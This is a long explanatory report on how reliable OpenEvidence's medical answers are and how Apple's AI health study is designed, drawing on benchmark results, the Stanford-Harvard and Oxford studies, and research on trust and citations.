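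Both comparisons are out of date. OpenEvidence replaced its standard model in September 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models than those tested.

### Darwin's perfect examination score

Darwin, an OpenEvidence model that ordinary users cannot use, scored 100% on MedQA in September. According to Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, this was the first perfect score on the test. Three months earlier, the company had dismissed MedQA, saying its answers leak into training. Nadler says OpenEvidence keeps those answers out of its training. If it did so for Darwin, the score is impressive, but outsiders cannot check.

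OpenEvidence had also announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing examination in 2025. Kucharski wondered whether the company would have called the exam unrepresentative if its AI had done badly. The NYU team then measured OpenEvidence's accuracy at 89.6% on questions in the same style. The two figures could both be right, because a company can test its most capable model while doctors use a faster one. For the same reason, Darwin's score is a poor guide to the accuracy of the answers doctors get, and it may be no better a guide to those in the study app.

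A multiple-choice exam also removes much of what makes a real question difficult. The doctor who wanted to choose an anticoagulant for the 78-year-old woman with failing kidneys didn't include her weight or creatinine level in the question. An exam question about the dose would include both, because otherwise it would have no single correct answer. The right treatment is always among the options in an exam, so a model can't fail by omitting it. The model also doesn't have to find a source, explain that the trials excluded patients like this one, or recommend a blood test next month.

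### Harmful errors in the Stanford-Harvard study

Wu and colleagues examined those missing parts of an answer. They first posted their study in December 2025 and added results for OpenEvidence and three other clinical tools in July 2026. They used 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a Stanford specialist for advice, with details changed to protect the patients. For each case they listed many possible actions, good and bad, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. An answer made an error of omission if it left out a needed action, rated 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommended a harmful one, rated 3 or less. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

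The team also wrote ten variants of each case with changes that should not affect the advice, which made 1,100 tasks in all. Every system did worse on the variants, though the clinical tools declined less than the general-purpose models.

The overall score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P (precision) is the share of recommended actions that the physicians judged appropriate, and R (recall) is the share of appropriate actions that the answer included. Errors are weighted 1 if mild, 8 if moderate and 24 if severe. For example, if a patient needs four minor pieces of advice and one test whose omission could cause severe harm, an answer with only the test has a recall of 24/28, or 86%, while an answer with only the advice has a recall of 4/28, or 14%.

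Palmer reported that the four clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. Even the best tool made such an error in about one case in 34. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The differences among the clinical tools were not statistically significant, so Doximity, a professional network for doctors with its own AI assistant, had little basis for claiming that it had beaten OpenEvidence.

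More than 80% of the severe errors across all systems were omissions. This fits the NYU reviewers' complaints about OpenEvidence, although the two studies reached different conclusions about whether general-purpose models are any better. The Stanford-Harvard group gave the systems full case descriptions and scored whole treatment plans, which may suit the clinical tools better than short questions do. The automated marking also often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, though a doctor might well have understood.

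Lazarus (2026) reported in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* that Nadler objected that the researchers had allowed "re-tests" for AI systems with perfect memories, and that nobody had peer-reviewed the work. One company asked for a second round of manual testing because it was updating its product, and Wu and colleagues published both results, but the error rates above come from automated tests. The team kept 70% of its cases private, and none of the systems did suspiciously better on the public ones. Nadler's complaint does little to weaken the main finding, which favours his company.

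### What physicians chose and what was correct

On 20 July OpenEvidence publicised a different part of the study, a randomised trial with 101 physicians. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 through the researchers' chat window, and two with any resource they liked. In the free-choice cases, physicians used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their plans and "every other external AI combined" for 19.8%. The company called this a sign of physicians' trust.

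There were 202 free-choice plans, so the percentages correspond to 45 and 40. The claim therefore rests on a difference of five plans.

The term "external" excludes the researchers' GPT-5.4 window, which physicians could also use in the free-choice cases. Wu and colleagues recorded 222 cases in which one of 72 physicians sent that window at least one message. Those physicians had only 144 cases in the GPT-5.4 part of the trial, so at least 78 of the 222 came from other parts. Unless some physicians broke the rules in the cases without AI, they used GPT-5.4 for at least 78 of the 202 free-choice plans, compared with 45 for OpenEvidence. Physicians may use a chat window already on the screen, or an app already on their phones, because it is convenient rather than because they trust it.

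OpenEvidence's popularity would not show that its answers are accurate. The trial's evidence on accuracy is the quality of physicians' plans, which improved when they had access to AI. The researchers assigned GPT-5.4 to cases at random but did not do so with OpenEvidence, so the trial cannot isolate OpenEvidence's effect. Physicians who picked it may have differed from the others, or picked it for easier cases. Even with GPT-5.4, physicians often left out good advice from the model, and their plans scored lower than those the leading models produced alone.

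### Citations and smaller studies

OpenEvidence had a clearer advantage two years earlier. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), one physician reviewer found OpenEvidence's output "essentially free from hallucinations" and considered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unreliable for anything beyond basic medical information. General-purpose models have since improved greatly, and the ones Feng and colleagues tested could search the web.

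*Promise or Precaution* describes a test in which eleven clinicians in six countries searched for ten common conditions and rated the results themselves. They judged about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate, but the score for comprehensiveness was only 73%. Answers matched treatment guidelines better for the United States than for other countries, which is less of a concern for the Apple study because it admits only US adults. The test had only 80 ratings and no comparison product, so it is mainly useful as further evidence that OpenEvidence's answers are more often incomplete than false.

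Much less is known about whether OpenEvidence's citations support its answers. Lotan and colleagues found attribution errors in three abstracts but did not test citation support, and Wu and colleagues did not score citations. So neither study can show how often OpenEvidence makes citation errors like those in the anticoagulant example.

### From clinicians' questions to lay users' questions

Most of the questions in these studies came from clinicians, who usually know which facts matter. One physician in the sample from Feng and colleagues asked whether oral fluconazole, an antifungal drug, is contraindicated in pregnancy and what to use instead. A lay user might ask what to take for a yeast infection and not mention that she is pregnant. The woman with failing kidneys might ask for the safest blood thinner at her age, and an answer accurate for most 78-year-olds could be wrong for her. An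 Oxford researcher who tested chatbots with lay users told OPB that people don't know what to tell the model (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026).

HealthBench is a partial exception, because it includes conversations written from a lay user's point of view as well as a clinician's. But the published overall scores combine the two, and the NYU and Feng studies reached opposite conclusions on HealthBench. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) notes that standard tests contain too few patients' questions, and cites a physician-led evaluation in which 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions were unsafe. Those figures are for chatbots in general and may not apply to OpenEvidence.

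OpenEvidence might make fewer serious errors with lay users than with the Stanford cases, which were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist. Many lay users will ask about simpler problems, such as a sore throat or a cholesterol result. Its errors could be more dangerous, though, because a lay user is less likely to notice an omission. If an answer about a new drug leaves out the follow-up blood test, a doctor may order it from habit, but a patient probably won't know that the test exists.

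Nadler says doctors can tell how far to trust OpenEvidence "because they went to medical school, because they're experts, because they're doctors." He told Palmer that they start with questions they know the answers to, then move on to harder ones. Most participants in the Apple study can't check the tool this way. They will also read a version that Apple has reworded in plainer language, and none of these studies tested whether the rewording keeps the warnings and follow-up advice.

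## What the study app does and what the study measures

OpenEvidence supplies the medical content in the study app, and Apple handles the rest, from the sign-up to the surveys.

### A question about resting heart rate

ABC News gives the example of someone who asks how to improve their resting heart rate, the number of times the heart beats per minute at rest. Suppose a 52-year-old participant types, "How can I lower my resting heart rate?" after her watch records a rise in her average from 66 to 78 beats over three months.

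By then she has given informed consent and answered questions about herself, including her age and education, according to Inquisitr's *Apple seeks up to 200,000 U.S. participants for AI health study* (2026). She has also decided whether to share HealthKit data, the health measurements and records on her iPhone. Apple lists resting heart rate, activity, sleep and lab results as examples.

She could have dictated the question through the phone's keyboard but could not have asked Siri. She could also have tapped a question that the app suggested, as the screenshots in GadgetBond's *Apple launches Health AI Study with OpenEvidence* (2026) show. Suggestions help people who don't know what to ask. But if many participants use them, Apple will learn less about the vague, incomplete questions that people write themselves, which are the most likely to produce a wrong answer.

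Without her HealthKit data, the woman might read that 60 to 100 beats per minute is usual for adults and that exercise, better sleep and not smoking can lower the rate. This is true but might reassure her too much. With the data, the answer could address the rise of 12 beats. She may simply be exercising less, but anaemia, an overactive thyroid or a new medicine can also raise the heart rate. Apple did not include medicines in its examples of data types, so she may have to mention a new one herself.

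Apple did not say in its announcement which company combines the measurements with the medical content. If the phone sends them to OpenEvidence along with the question, OpenEvidence can search for causes of a rising heart rate. If Apple adds them afterwards, OpenEvidence searches only for ways to lower a heart rate, and the answer might mention her average of 78 without addressing why it has gone up. The first method gives a better answer but sends health data to another company.

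It is also unclear which OpenEvidence model handles the question. Lay users need Sackett's requests for missing facts more than doctors do, but may be less willing to wait 30 seconds for an answer.

### Rewording the answer

OpenEvidence writes for clinicians, so Apple uses its own technology to rewrite the result in plain language, according to ABC News. Suppose OpenEvidence's answer includes "Consider CBC and TSH if the increase persists without an evident cause." CBC is a blood count, which can reveal anaemia, and TSH is a thyroid test. A good plain version would be "If your heart rate stays up and you don't know why, ask your doctor about blood tests for anaemia and thyroid problems."

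A worse version would be "Many things can raise your heart rate, so keep an eye on it." It is even easier to read and contains nothing false, but it omits the blood tests. The woman could not tell that anything was missing unless the app also let her see OpenEvidence's original text. Omissions were already the most common kind of severe error in the Stanford-Harvard tests, and rewording could introduce more.

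Rewording can also leave a sentence with a citation that no longer supports it. Suppose OpenEvidence writes that endurance training lowered resting heart rate by a few beats on average, and cites a review of trials that supports this. If Apple's version becomes "Regular exercise will bring your heart rate down", the link still leads to the same review, but an average result does not show that every reader's heart rate will fall. Apple says participants will see "linked, peer-reviewed clinical citations that ground each response". To ensure this, someone would have to check the citations again after the rewording, and Apple has not announced such a check.

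### Guardrails

Apple says the app's guardrails "are intended to detect certain concerning questions" and to suggest that the participant follow up with a provider or other resources. "Certain" could mean only a few kinds of questions. Press accounts go a little further than Apple's description. Technopolis News' *Apple partners with OpenEvidence to study AI health answers* (2026) describes an app that directs users to specific providers when a question concerns a medical issue.

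The woman's question about lowering her heart rate sounds harmless, so a check that looked only at questions would probably not flag it. If her resting rate had reached 125, she would need prompt medical attention, but only her HealthKit data would show it. Similarly, a person with chest pain might ask only how to sleep better. Apple has not said whether the guardrails also check the measurements or the finished answer. The app does not provide live medical monitoring, so she cannot count on it to warn her about a dangerous reading on its own.

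A guardrail also has to balance missed emergencies against false alarms. Suppose 200,000 participants ask two questions a month each, and one question in 1,000 is urgent. That is 400 urgent questions out of 400,000 a month. A guardrail that caught 95% of them would miss 20. If it also flagged 2% of the harmless questions, it would raise about 8,000 false alarms a month, and fewer than one warning in 20 would be genuine. Participants might soon start ignoring the warnings. These numbers are invented, but urgent questions are probably rare enough to cause the same problem in practice. Apple has not published its guardrails' error rates.

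The content of a warning matters as much as its timing. Advice to "follow up with a provider" would suit the woman with the rising heart rate, who could wait for an appointment, but it could be dangerously weak for someone with crushing chest pain, who should call an ambulance.

### Preparing for a doctor's visit

Apple also wants to explore whether the app can help people prepare to see their own doctors. It says the app may help them work out what to ask, according to *Can AI answer your health questions?* (Quasim, 2026). The screenshots in GadgetBond include an AI-generated summary of a user's health metrics. For the woman in the example, a useful summary would take her doctor half a minute to read and would list her average heart rate in each of the three months, any change in her sleep or exercise, and a question about blood tests.

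Apple did not describe a document that the participant could give her doctor, or a way to send one to the doctor's records. For now, she would probably have to show the doctor her phone or repeat what she had read.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argued in Apple's press release that patients and clinicians use AI tools from "separate worlds". He thinks patients would arrive better prepared if both groups used versions of the same trustworthy tools. A shared tool would help if it let the doctor quickly find the sources the patient had read, but it can also give both the same error. If OpenEvidence failed to mention a thyroid test to the woman, and her doctor then consulted OpenEvidence, the second answer might seem to confirm the first. A doctor who used another source would be more likely to catch the omission.

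### Where the questions and health data go

Apple promises in its press release that study data will not be used to train AI models. Two other privacy claims appear only in press reports, which attribute them to Apple. Technopolis News and Quasim report that Apple anonymises the data before they reach a secure third-party cloud provider, and that OpenEvidence deletes each question and answer within 24 hours. Inquisitr adds that the iPhone processes each question first and removes identifying details before OpenEvidence receives it. The three reports appeared within about a day of the launch and may all rely on the same briefing, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

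None of them names the cloud provider. OpenEvidence already runs its models on several clouds through Baseten, so the provider could be one of those, or it could be one that Apple chose for the study.

Removing a name or phone number from a question is easy, but it is much harder to anonymise a question from a school bus driver in a small town who mentions her rare blood disease. A neighbour could recognise her from those details alone. Deleting those details would protect her privacy, but the answer may depend on the disease. Age also helps to identify a person, and it can change the correct dose of a drug such as apixaban. The phone therefore has to leave some revealing details in the question, or the answers will be worse.

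Inquisitr also cites a Unite.AI report that, according to the app's App Store privacy label, the app may collect identifiers and link them to a user's identity, for analytics and to make the app work. The label and the claim about anonymous questions can both be true, because the claim concerns only what OpenEvidence and the cloud provider receive. But the label does mean that participants are probably not anonymous to Apple, which needs some way to match each participant's January and February surveys.

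The 24-hour limit applies to OpenEvidence. Apple says it has security measures for "the study data it maintains", but doesn't specify in the announcement whether those data include the questions and answers or how long it will keep them. Keeping the text could leave Apple with a large collection of private health questions, but without it nobody will be able to check later whether an answer was correct. If the woman complains in a monthly survey that the app falsely reassured her, OpenEvidence will normally have deleted the exchange by then. Only Apple's copy could show whether the mistake was in OpenEvidence's answer or in the rewording.

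The promise about training is also narrower than it may sound, because Apple could use the results to choose between two models, rewrite their instructions or adjust the guardrails without training a model on the data. Given the study's stated aim, participants can expect their answers to influence future products.

Apple uses an app called Research for some of its other studies, and that app's privacy terms are more detailed. Apple says users of that app can stop sharing data with any study at any time, and that Apple cannot read their contact information. The new study has its own app, so participants can't assume that the same terms apply. The consent form may resolve this and some of the other open questions. Which privacy laws protect the data depends partly on which company holds it.

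### Who can join and what they do

| Feature | Detail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 200,000 participants | Apple |
| Participants | US residents aged 21 or older | Inquisitr |
| Phone | iPhone 15 Pro or later with Apple Intelligence, running iOS 26 or later | Apple |
| Length | More than 12 months | Technopolis News; Quasim |
| Sign-up | Informed consent and questions about age, education and other characteristics | Inquisitr |
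| After an answer | Ratings for accuracy, relevance and other qualities, with optional comments | Inquisitr |
| Surveys | Monthly | Technopolis News; Quasim |
| HealthKit data | Optional | Apple |

Technopolis News lists the iPhone 15 as sufficient for the study, but the standard iPhone 15 cannot run Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for recent devices. AppleInsider's *New Apple health study wants to find out how much you trust* (2026) calls the project year-long, and ABC News describes the surveys as occasional. Apple gave neither a length nor a survey schedule in its press release.

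The phone requirement is puzzling because, as Quasim reports, the study app works separately from Siri and Apple Intelligence. The app may need a newer phone to run an AI model on the device, perhaps to remove identifying details or reword answers, but Apple has not confirmed this.

### Trust

Participants' ratings can show which answers people trust. Apple could compare ratings of short and long answers, or of answers about sleep and about lab results, and see whether trust rises or falls over a year. Few studies of health chatbots have followed so many people for so long.

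But a better goal than high trust is calibrated trust, which is high when an answer is right and low when it is wrong. Imagine 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. One group of participants trusts 765 of the right answers and 85 of the wrong ones. Another trusts 845 of the right answers and only 5 of the wrong ones. Both groups trust 850 answers, so each would show 85% trust in a survey. Yet the first group trusts right and wrong answers at the same rate, while the second can nearly always tell them apart.

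To distinguish between the two groups, Apple needs to know which answers are wrong, and it can't learn this from the participants' accuracy ratings. Someone without medical training who gives an answer five stars for accuracy is mostly reporting that it sounded right, so the rating is another measure of trust. Clinicians would have to check the accuracy of at least a sample of the answers, without seeing the participants' ratings. Apple lists "the quality of responses" among the things it will examine, but it did not say in its announcement who will judge it.

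Apple could also record how often people open the citations, which would be useful but hard to interpret. A participant may skip the links because she trusts the answer too much, or because the last one she opened led to an abstract she couldn't understand.

### Comprehension

The easiest way to measure comprehension is to ask people whether they understood, but they may not know what they missed. The woman with the rising heart rate might truthfully say yes after reading that many things can raise it, without knowing that she should ask about blood tests. Plain language could make this problem worse, because readers have less reason to suspect they missed something when an answer is easy to read.

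A better survey would test her by asking, for example, which change in her heart rate should prompt a call to the doctor, or what she plans to do if the rate is still 78 next month. Clinicians could then compare her reply with both OpenEvidence's original answer and the version she read. If she understood Apple's text perfectly but did not know about the tests, the rewording would be at fault.

Because Apple asks about education at sign-up, it can check whether people who left school early understand the answers less well than graduates do. That comparison would be among the most valuable results if Apple tests comprehension instead of relying on people's impressions. John Brownstein, a Harvard professor and ABC News contributor, similarly said researchers need to learn whether people understand the answers and "trust them appropriately".

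### Behaviour

Apple is also interested in "everyday health actions". If participants share HealthKit data, Apple could see whether those who asked about exercise became more active. That would be stronger evidence than a survey, since people often overestimate how much they exercise. For most other actions, such as seeing a doctor or stopping a medicine, Apple would probably have to rely on what participants report.

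Even accurate measurements would not show that the app caused a change. People tend to ask about their heart rate when it is unusually high, perhaps during a stressful month or after an infection, and it often falls again without any advice, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. If the participants who ask average 78 beats per minute and then 74 a month later, the app may have helped, but some or all of the drop might have happened anyway.

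Participants can also consult other sources. According to Inquisitr, OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 that its users ask more than 300 million health questions a week. Many participants presumably use ChatGPT too. If one of them sees a doctor after asking both chatbots about a symptom, researchers can't attribute the visit entirely to the study app.

A comparison group would solve much of this. Apple could make a random half of new participants wait a month before using the app, then compare the two halves. Oxford researchers included a control group in an earlier experiment on how well lay people use chatbots. Apple did not mention a comparison group in its announcement, and apparently everyone who enrolls can use the app.

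Apple does plan to explore how personal data affect relevance and understanding. If it compares participants who share HealthKit data with those who don't, higher relevance ratings from the first group might not be due to the data, because people who share may be more enthusiastic about technology or more worried about their health. Apple could instead take only people who agree to share and randomly choose whether the app uses their data for a given answer. With 10,000 people in each group, a tenth of the planned participants in total, it could measure the difference in a yes-or-no result to within about 1.4 percentage points.

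### Who will be missing from the results

If all 200,000 places fill and everyone answers a yes-or-no question, the margin of error from chance will be at most about 0.2 percentage points. That margin does not include any error that arises because the participants will not be a random sample of Americans.

Participants must own an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model that runs Apple Intelligence. The 15 Pro cost $999 when it came out in 2023. This requirement excludes people with Android phones and older or cheaper iPhones, so the study will probably underrepresent poorer people. Many of them have more trouble getting to a doctor and might rely more heavily on a free health app. The age limit also excludes 18- to 20-year-olds, although about half of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 35% of all adults, according to a Pew Research Center finding cited by ABC News.

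Volunteers also differ from other people with the same phone. Someone who distrusts AI or worries about privacy is less likely to download an app that asks for health data, which is a serious problem for a study of trust. Apple collects participants' age and education, so it can give more weight to older or less educated participants to match the US population. It can't do the same for distrust of AI unless it knows how common that is among people who didn't join.

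More people will drop out during the year. Suppose 20% of participants complete the last survey and 80% of them find the app helpful, while only half of those who quit would agree. The survey result would be 80%, but the true figure for everyone who joined would be 56%. Dropouts are common even when the subject is urgent. In the Apple Heart Study, which tested the watch's irregular-pulse warnings on about 419,000 people, only 1,376 of the 2,161 people who received a warning returned the 90-day survey. Participants in the new study can also decline to share survey responses and keep using the app, so far fewer people may answer any given question than enroll.

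The surveys could miss the people most harmed by an answer. Someone who became seriously ill after false reassurance from the app may not be filling in surveys a month later.

The app will probably change during the study. OpenEvidence replaced its standard model in September 2026 and will likely replace it again within a year. If trust rises from spring to autumn, participants may have learned to use the app, dissatisfied participants may have left, or the answers may have improved. Apple would need to record which model version produced each answer to tell these explanations apart.

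### Oversight and the sponsors' interests

For comparison, Apple opened the earlier Apple Health Study in 2025 with Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Apple runs it through the Research app to look for early signs of changes in health (Apple, 2025). Veeva's *Apple Health Study* reproduces the study's entry in a public trial registry, which classes it as observational, meaning the researchers watch what happens without assigning people to different treatments. Registration puts a description of the study on record before the results are known, but as this entry shows, it doesn't guarantee a comparison group.

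Apple's press release for the new study names no principal investigator, ethics board, registry entry or academic partner. Wachter appears in it as a supporter of the idea, but Apple did not give him a role in the research. The study may still have these safeguards, since companies often leave such details out of press releases. The informed consent process suggests that Apple is following at least some of the usual rules for research on people, and the consent form may name an ethics board.

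A registry entry would be especially valuable here because the study could produce so many results. Apple could examine trust, clarity, relevance, doctor visits and changes in exercise, each for several age groups and kinds of question, and some of the results will almost certainly be favorable. If Apple has not said in advance which results matter most, readers won't know whether the published findings are typical or the best of many.

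Both sponsors would benefit from favorable results. Apple could use them to promote any future product, and OpenEvidence could cite them as proof that the public trusts its answers. OpenEvidence already overstated a small result in July, when it presented a difference of five treatment plans as a sign of physicians' trust.

Apple also has good reasons to look for failures. It would be much better for Apple to learn that people misunderstand the answers during a study than after adding them to every iPhone. According to the press release, consumer health tools of this kind can give incomplete or unclear responses. Apple's researchers may therefore do careful, honest work, but the company could still publish mainly the favorable results.

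Apple plans to make the findings broadly available, according to Inquisitr, though it gave no date or journal. To check claims about trust or comprehension, outside researchers would need to see the answers alongside the participants' ratings. Apple would have to find a way to share those without revealing people's private health questions.

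## Whether cited medical answers help people without medical training

A doctor reading an OpenEvidence answer has usually talked to the patient and can ignore a sentence that doesn't fit, while a participant in the Apple study has only the answer, the links and what she knows about herself. Apple has not published any results, so the best evidence on how lay users manage comes from earlier experiments, especially a large trial at the University of Oxford.

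### What a clinician adds

In the anticoagulant example, the doctor knew to mention the woman's failing kidneys, and a specialist might have remembered that the main apixaban trial excluded patients like her. If she later phoned about black stools, the doctor would suspect internal bleeding and send her to hospital the same day.

The woman might know none of this. She knows things her doctor doesn't, such as how often she falls or forgets a tablet, but may not realise they matter.

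In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who co-wrote the Oxford study writes that medical schools have for decades taught students to build a rapport, ask careful questions, learn what the patient fears or expects, explain the findings and agree on a plan. A cited answer helps with the explanation, but a lay user alone with an app has to manage the questions and the plan unless the app does some of that work.

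### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in Nature Medicine in February 2026. For the trial, they recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024 and paid each £2.25. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including a cold, gallstones and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario included the patient's symptoms, medical history and some details of their life. Some of this information was irrelevant, so participants had to work out what mattered.

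Participants imagined having the symptoms at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Naming at least one condition on the list counted as a correct answer.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. Command R+ searches the open web before it answers. People in the control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group produced 600 responses.

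The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

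The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but participants who used the same models did so in less than 34.5%. Participants chose the right course of action in less than 44.2% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did, and was better at naming conditions. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among chatbot users. If about a third of chatbot users succeeded, a little under half of the control group did. The NHS website may have helped the control group, because doctors and editors write it for the British public. Americans have no single equivalent, so a US control group might have done worse.

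Even so, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. Apple should therefore be careful with satisfaction scores, since people can like a tool that hasn't improved their decisions.

Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% but participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time, which is a further reason to discount Darwin's perfect MedQA score. They also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they found different scenarios difficult.

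### What went wrong in the conversations

ABC News, covering the launch of the Apple study, reported the 95% and 35% figures and said that people reach the wrong answer "when trying to understand dense guidance". That explanation fits Apple's plan to reword OpenEvidence's text, but it isn't in the paper. The researchers did not measure how dense the answers were, and they described different problems.

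Some of the problems began with the user's first message. The team closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario described severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

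The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, attributes about half of the mistakes to users. The paper doesn't quite support this. It found that 16 of 30 randomly sampled conversations started badly, but the sample included successful conversations, so the figure isn't the share of mistakes that users caused. Andrew Bean, the paper's lead author, told the Times that the burden should not necessarily fall on users, because chatbots could ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

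The models also made mistakes. One recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. Small differences in wording could reverse the advice. Two participants with the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o told the one who added that the headache had come on suddenly to go to the emergency room. It told the other that it might be a migraine or tension headache and advised resting in a dark, quiet room.

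That second answer was four short sentences in plain words. The problem was that the model had no information about how the headache had started, and its answer didn't include a question about it, so rewording the answer would not have made it safer.

Many participants also received a correct suggestion and failed to use it. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, twice as often as participants named one at the end. A typical conversation contained 2.2 possible conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. Two participants said, in effect, that they made their choice because the AI had seemed sure of itself. Another apparently held back information on purpose and later used it to test the model's suggestions.

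Clearer writing might help. According to the GP's account in Gavi, participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis. An answer that put the most dangerous possibility first and explained how to recognise it would be harder to overlook. ABC's explanation may therefore be partly right, but it can't account for the conversations in which the model never mentioned the right condition.

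### How much better sources could help

When given the full scenario, the models failed to name a relevant condition in about 5% of cases, while participants using them failed in more than 65%. If better sources had corrected all the models' own misses and changed nothing else, the participants' failure rate would have fallen by about 5 percentage points. The other 60 points came from the interaction between the participants and the models. On this reasoning, OpenEvidence's journals could do little for the public.

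However, the scoring probably exaggerates the 60-point difference. An answer got credit if it included at least one correct condition, and wrong guesses were not penalized. Participants listed 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that lists five has many more chances to be right, even if a patient would not know which of the five to worry about.

The reasoning also fails for the more important question of where to seek care. Given the full scenario, the models still chose the wrong course of action about 44% of the time, and people using them did only about 12 percentage points worse. The right kind of medical content could therefore make a large difference. Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI at Mass General Brigham, told the Times that models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and are exposed to much less of the judgement doctors acquire through experience. It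 isn't clear that journal articles would fix that, since trial reports seldom explain when to call an ambulance, though some guidelines do.

Command R+ offers a small test of whether retrieval helps. It was the most likely of the three models to mention a relevant condition in conversation, perhaps because it searched the web, but its users did no better in the end than users of the other two. It was also the weakest at naming conditions from the full scenario, and it searched the open internet rather than licensed journals and guidelines, so we can infer little from this result about OpenEvidence's collection. The result does suggest that lay users can fail to benefit from a good answer, whatever its source.

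Good sources can also help a system ask better questions. A system that retrieves a headache guideline before it replies may find that sudden onset is a warning sign and ask about it. OpenEvidence's Sackett model asks for missing details more often than the default one does. If the study app did the same, it might recover some of the 60 lost points.

### Tests of newer models

The three models tested in the Oxford study are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models and real participants. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that ChatGPT's models had become significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to know more medicine but are unsure whether users will benefit.

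Researchers have tested later models without lay users, mostly on how urgently a patient needs care:

- *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* covers 16 ChatGPT models and 45 cases. The best model was right 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall.
- Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, reported that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies among ten simulated cases. The NHS's online symptom checker underrated one of them.
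- ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that can read data from Apple Health, underestimated more than half of the medical emergencies in a test that Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) describes.
- Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, found that a commercial model kept underrating urgent symptoms in cases written in Japanese.

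Brown's result is encouraging but is based on only five emergencies. A system that missed 20% of emergencies would still catch all five about a third of the time.

Other researchers worry about the opposite error. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that almost all the models in one study recommended care more often than necessary. The same model can make both errors if it tends to suggest an appointment in the next few days, which is unnecessary for a cold and too late for meningitis.

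On average, models still judge urgency somewhat better than the public does. In the studies covered by one review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, language models were right 58% to 76% of the time and lay people 47% to 62%. Many people would therefore do better if they followed the model's advice. But in interviews for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people use these tools to gather and analyse information, then combine it with what they already know and make the final decision themselves.

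Having the AI ask follow-up questions is the most promising change. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes four studies by Google researchers with 163 people who asked about their own health. Participants valued an AI that first asked for details, even if they had to wait several turns for an answer. In a randomised comparison, they rated such a system more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. These ratings came from lay users, so they don't show that the advice was more accurate.

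Clarifying questions could also make people too trusting. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that these questions raise trust and notes that researchers know little about how they affect people's scrutiny of a wrong answer. A patient who has answered six careful questions may feel that a doctor has examined her. Longer conversations are also harder for the models. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) examined chatbots' conversations with online participants about simulated medical scenarios and found that weaknesses in structure and sensitivity became more apparent as the conversations went on.

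### Whether citations earn trust they don't deserve

OpenEvidence's links let a doctor check an answer. For a lay user they may work mainly as a sign of quality.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their choice to a website that ran on ChatGPT. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some of those who saw citations got relevant links, while others got random links from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

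People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and the researchers report that this held even when the links were random, although people trusted random links less than relevant ones. Five citations earned no more trust than one. The experiment varied the links but not the accuracy of the answers, so it does not show whether people would trust a false medical claim as readily as a true one.

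Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%, and more than half of the participants never checked one. These figures may overstate how often people check sources, because participants could see a citation's web address by hovering the mouse over it, which takes far less effort than opening a paper and finding the relevant sentence.

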